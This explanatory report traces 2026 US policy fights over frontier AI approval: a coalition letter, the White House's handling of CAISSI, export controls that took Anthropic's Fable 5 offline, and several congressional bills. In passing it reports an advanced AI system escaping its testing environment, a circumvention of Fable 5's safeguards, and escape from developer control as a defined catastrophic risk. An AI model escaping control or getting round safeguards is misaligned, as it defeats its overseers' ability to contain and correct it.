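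By then, groups on both the left and right wanted the framework published. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They accepted that he might need to withhold some portions, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

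The Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, had signed the May letter, also signed this one, but Humans First did not. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour light regulation, signed too, although most of the other signers were progressive, consumer or civil liberties groups. Supporters and opponents of government approval could agree on publication because supporters want to see whether the review is strict enough and opponents want to see whether it has become a licensing requirement.

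### CAISSI and the White House

In late September Trump turned to another voluntary measure. After a meeting with him, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News. The signers of the May letter had written that the public could not trust the companies to police themselves.

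The AP reported on 8 November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. CAISI was an obvious candidate to do the checking. It had been renamed CAISSI some time between August and early October; the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. But Chris Fall had resigned as director after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

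Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved in running the centre, and that its staff had been told to report informally to an office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report from The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before that. All of these sources were anonymous, but both accounts describe control moving towards the White House.

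Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It needs money, but a larger budget would not help outsiders detect political interference if the centre kept its findings secret.

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, and has never had the formal independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has no power to refuse a model's release, so political pressure on its staff can distort a report but cannot directly keep a product off the market. If Trump had created an approval power by executive order, as the signers of the May letter asked, he could have given the final decision to officials who answered to him in the same way.

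## How export controls were used to stop a released model

Ten days after Trump signed the order creating a voluntary review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The department relied on export-control law, which restricts foreign countries' and foreign nationals' access to American technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that law against a specific frontier model.

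### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

Congress passed the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to certain countries.

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. For this rule to apply, someone must have "released" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS interpreted "released" narrowly in 2016, so a brief look at an item or potential access to it is not necessarily a release.

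BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

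### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which passed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, which had no such limits on cyber work.

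Officials acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

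The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, who had helped stop the May draft of the executive order, defended the directive. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

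A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Several sources told Fox Business the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. But the agencies had not yet designed the review, so Anthropic had no agreed test to pass.

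On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

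That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of exempted organisations at more than 100, including federal agencies. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only to users whom officials had approved.

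The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes stronger safeguards as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. Anthropic acknowledged that they would block more harmless requests from programmers. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards.
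- It would tell the government promptly about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company presented the list as its own proposal for closer collaboration, so it is unclear how much of it the government demanded. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had found inadequate.

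Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes an X post in which Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order with a clause stating that its review should not be read as a mandatory licensing system.

### GPT-5.6 and later interventions

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit its next release to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

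OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected them to approve each customer. OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

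No law required OpenAI to agree to the White House's request, but while it was deciding, a government directive was keeping its main competitor's best model off the market. Sacks had defended the Anthropic directive, but after the White House approached OpenAI, he warned that the country would deviate from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

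In July CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI allowed to use their restricted cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which repeats the report, links the change to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. A White House official answered that the administration does not approve releases and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026). That description is defensible for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it does not fit Fable 5.

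The next known request concerned foreign governments. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners abroad. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so such a delay could deprive developers of some of their most experienced outside testers.

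BIS later wrote a general rule about remote access, but it covers hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and, among other things, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the rule is public and applies to every exporter.

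### How this compared with what the letter asked for

In June the government used something like the veto that the Humans First letter had requested, but only after the model's release. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 three days after it became public, by which time any attacker who wanted to use it had had a chance to try. His letter applied to one company, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing at which to contest the decision.

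The request to OpenAI was closer in timing to the signers' proposal, because officials intervened before the launch. But it had no legal force, and nobody outside the discussions could see what would have satisfied the officials.

Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that although Trump's order did not formally create an "FDA for AI", the administration may have created one in practice. He considers this worse than formal approval because Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back, over a concern another company had raised. The comparison with medicines goes a little too far, because a drug company needs approval for every new medicine, while officials are known to have intervened over only a few AI models.

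Londoño also concludes that companies that skip the voluntary review will probably face retaliation. Fable 5 is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model's safeguards before release, and export controls still stopped it. Testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, is better evidence. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing a penalty for avoiding the review, which makes it hard to call voluntary.

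Kessler defended the directive, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally signed off on the letter. He said the law did not require them to. He expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

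The government's best argument is the need for speed. Writing a rule and taking public comments can take months, and a model that helps people break into networks could do serious damage in days. But urgency justifies only a temporary restriction. It does not justify leaving a company without a hearing in the weeks afterwards, or leaving its competitors unaware of the standard officials applied. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for intermediate remedies. It says the government currently relies on "blunt tools" because it has no standard process for evaluating models and no proportionate response when it finds a problem.

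Anthropic agreed with the signers that the government should be able to block a frontier model, but objected to how Lutnick had done it. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power when an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement on 12 June, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling every model with a weakness this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry. After the controls ended, Anthropic again called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

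### Whether a president could require approval without Congress

A president probably could not require approval for every frontier model without a new law. Existing laws offer ways to restrict some releases and pressure developers, but none clearly gives the president a veto over the sale of an AI model to Americans.

Of these powers, only export controls have taken a released model offline, and that use was legally doubtful. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using the first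 provision to restrict every foreign person in every country. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the second provision requires.

The department also had to assume that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never the model's weights. BIS had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some remote access. The vote suggests that House members thought BIS lacked this power.

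The government could reply that access to a model slowly transfers the technology, because foreign developers can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this is arguable. But it justifies restricting dangerous answers better than it justifies banning the whole model, unless the developer's safeguards can't be trusted to block those answers.

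Even if the courts accepted all of this, export controls apply only to foreign persons. The June directive became a worldwide ban because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can verify nationality could keep selling an unapproved model to American citizens and permanent residents, including criminals.

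The Defense Production Act, which Biden's 2023 order used only to require safety reports, would be less useful. A determined administration might try to base a veto on the president's power under the act to direct materials and services towards national defence. However, the president can use that power to control general distribution in the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence. A model would be hard to describe as scarce because its developer can copy it at will.

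Under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can restrict transactions in which a foreign national has an interest. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so remote access is easier to restrict under this law than under the export rules. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers it a weaker basis for the June directive, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. The law also would not cover a sale from one American to another.

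The president has more freedom over what the government buys. Agencies could make a review a condition of federal contracts, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May, but a company could avoid the review by giving up those contracts. The administration has also proposed contract terms that would give the government wide rights to use the AI it buys, according to HSF Kramer. Those terms cover the government's own use of a model, so they would not give officials control over its public release.

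Any approval rule could also face a free-speech challenge, because people use models to write and to find information, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. The rule would be most likely to survive if it covered only specific abilities, such as breaking into networks, because the government could then argue that it was regulating what a model does rather than the opinions it expresses. That argument would be much harder to make for targeted disinformation, which the signers also listed as a concern.

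Administrative law usually requires an agency to propose a rule, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review. A president who created an approval system under most statutes could expect lawsuits on these grounds. But Congress exempted most export control decisions under the 2018 act from these requirements, so challengers have to argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

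One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to Mayer Brown and TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*. It also argued that the models and their answers could be protected informational materials.

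Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether the directive was legal. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in less than three weeks. Another developer in that position would have good reason to do the same, so a court is less likely to ever rule on the government's theory.

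## Attempts to turn the demand into law

Humans First had asked Trump for an executive order, but a rule requiring government approval of every frontier model would probably need an act of Congress. By December 2026 a bill to create such a rule was before Congress, though a Democrat had written it. Humans First had meanwhile put much of its effort into stopping data centres. Some of the AI companies it distrusted had begun asking for binding rules themselves.

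### Humans First after May

In July Humans First organised a "National Day of Protest" against data centres, announcing it on social media and inviting local groups to sign up. Transformer went to a demonstration in Union County, New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain against a site planned by the company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise it, belonged to a residents' group that was already fighting data centres at council meetings. She learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

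Residents who oppose a data centre can complain to a local council, which may have the power to refuse it, but they have no comparable place to object to a frontier model. That makes data centres a good subject for recruiting supporters. But stopping a data centre in New Jersey does not get a model tested, nor does it delay the model's release, since the developer can rent computing power elsewhere. The protests could help the letter's cause only if Humans First persuaded protesters to care about model approval as well, or used the turnout to impress politicians.

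Kremer was trying the second of these. She met lawmakers as recently as 22 July to argue against data centres and for AI safety more broadly, and she planned to train more grassroots organisers. "I know the president can be moved on issues," she told Transformer. The group also announced an anti-data-centre bus tour for September, in the style of her Tea Party Express tours. The new emphasis increased the hostility of free-market conservatives, who already regarded Humans First as radical.

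Bannon was also working with people far outside Trump's coalition. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) previewed a "Pro-Human Assembly" that the Future of Life Institute had arranged for 15 September. Bannon was to speak there alongside Senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic before quitting over safety fears. The other announced speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a Catholic archbishop and two Hollywood actors.

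This was the broad alliance behind the Pro-Human Declaration in March, and Humans First had given up its own version of that alliance in April. A broad alliance is useful in Congress, where a bill needs votes from both parties, but its members want different things. Megan Garcia, another speaker, lost her son to suicide after he interacted with a chatbot. She told Curi that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Some other speakers mainly wanted to make AI an issue in the midterm elections.

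In October Humans First released its "America First AI Policy" platform. The headline of Gold's report mentions export controls and visa restrictions, but not government approval. Export controls fit Kremer's earlier argument about China, but neither measure would stop a company from releasing an untested model to Americans. The headline is weak evidence that Humans First had dropped the demand, since headlines usually focus on what is new, but the group was no longer presenting itself chiefly as a campaign for approval.

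### The Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act

The first detailed proposal in the House of Representatives came within three weeks of the letter. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order for a voluntary review.

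The draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, they would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check the developers' work, and each violation would cost a developer $1 million. The trade association NetChoice objected that the audits could expose companies' trade secrets.

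An opinion article in the same newspaper, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends using private auditors on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet. It explains that if an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The government could then stop the model only by persuading a judge, whereas the letter's approval rule would put the burden on the developer.

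The draft would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This was more contentious than its safety rules. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the May letter, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a report carried by ArcaMax. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

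On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a statement published by Trahan's office.

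The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more precise than the letter about which companies and dangers it covers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it was following the plan. The licensed verification organisations would also judge whether the plan and the company's precautions were good enough, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

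A risk counts as catastrophic under the bill if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition covers most of the letter's concerns about bioweapons and infrastructure. It leaves out elections and covers financial harm mainly when a model steals or hacks.

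The bill also says how safe a model must be, after critics of the White House had complained that nobody knew. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives examiners a standard to apply, but they would have to compare very uncertain benefits with very uncertain disasters, and a model that promised great medical advances could pass despite a substantial risk.

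The rules for verifiers address the weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed. A verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it had cleared turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This defence would give verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

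The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and stayed there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The Senate was no quicker to act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators were drafting a bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy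 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

### The bills of December 2026

By early December, there were three proposals stronger than the summer's drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows them alongside the June draft.

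| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block | Attorneys general can ask a court | The government can block dangerous models | The commerce secretary can block a release | No release without approval |
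| State laws | Overrides some for three years | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Republican support | Obernolte, its co-author | None formally; Trahan is still talking to Obernolte | Celeste Maloy of Utah | None |
| Stage reached | Partly reintroduced as the July FRONTIER Act, which stayed in committee | Revised by Trahan after the July version | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December |

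The MONITOR Act comes closest to the letter. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the four that would keep an advanced model off the market until someone in authority approved it, the part of the letter's demand that the White House had resisted most. It differs from the letter mainly in having independent organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

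Schiff led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial, so even a Republican who fully agreed with the Humans First letter might hesitate to cosponsor his bill.

The SAFE AI Act is closer to the letter on testing, because government evaluators would examine the models themselves. It is also stricter than the letter. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release, which might catch problems like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but unlike MONITOR, the draft would not require every advanced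 model to be approved before release.

The bill's sponsors sound much like the letter's signers. When Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, published an outline of the bill on 19 November, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself." Maloy said companies should show they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems went into wide use. She also liked that the bill left Utah and other states room for their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). After the White House's quarrel with Utah Republicans over Fiefia's bill, she had a local reason to want a federal law that did not override the states.

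The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

Dropping preemption removed the objection that Steinhauser, Roy and Bullock had made to the June draft, but it may also have reduced support for the FRONTIER Act. In July, its backers were still promoting it as an alternative to separate rules in every state. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Companies and Republicans who want one national law have less to gain from a federal bill that leaves stricter state laws in force.

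These bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should make it easier to get hearings and votes. But Trump could veto a bill he disliked, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so an approval law would need either his consent or support from many more Republicans than Maloy. A few other Republicans were moving in that direction. Representative Nathaniel Moran argued in an article for Transformer that Republicans who wanted to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

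Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies had already agreed to independent audits in September's voluntary commitment. The deadline put pressure on them to keep that promise, but it gave no one the legal power to stop a release.

### Why AI companies asked for binding rules

The letter's signers did not trust AI companies to police themselves, and by the autumn some of those companies were saying they should not have to police themselves. Anthropic was the first, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the blocking power in June. The export-control directive a few days later gave the company a practical reason to want such a power written into law, because a statute would restrict officials as well as the company.

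In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The signers were worried about AI systems that build better AI systems, and they did not ask for approval before each release. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, would direct CAISI to track such self-improvement.

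Competition helps explain why AI company leaders would ask to be regulated. A company that slows down alone loses customers and perhaps its lead, but if the law requires it to slow down, it can expect its American rivals to do the same. Several of the industry's most powerful leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, the weekend before the Pro-Human Assembly. Schiff welcomed this in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, but he wanted a law requiring them at every company.

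Anthropic offered Congress a much narrower proposal than the letter demanded. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damages. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the independent evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. The draft would also preempt some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented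 proposals the company had been making since June.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The June directive may be an example, since under the draft officials would have had to show that Fable 5 threatened an imminent catastrophe, and they probably could not have done so.

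Amodei asked for more in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. The power to block training would go further than the letter, which asked the government to step in only before release.

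As Axios reported in December, David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", repeating the accusation he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. He fears that Anthropic wants rules to hold back its competitors. The October draft gives his view some support, since it would have replaced state laws with a federal standard that Anthropic had helped to write. But a power to block the most capable models would most affect the few companies that build them, including Anthropic. Hashim's criticism is in some ways more damaging, because he thinks the October draft would mostly have protected Anthropic from the government.

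The companies' change of position did not win over the people who had asked for government approval of models in May. Bannon told Curi in September that "the Oligarchs" were finally having to admit that "they've lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration". Kremer had complained to Transformer over the summer that big technology companies had "built a moat around the White House". Their distrust is consistent with wanting binding rules, and Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the approval rule they had requested.
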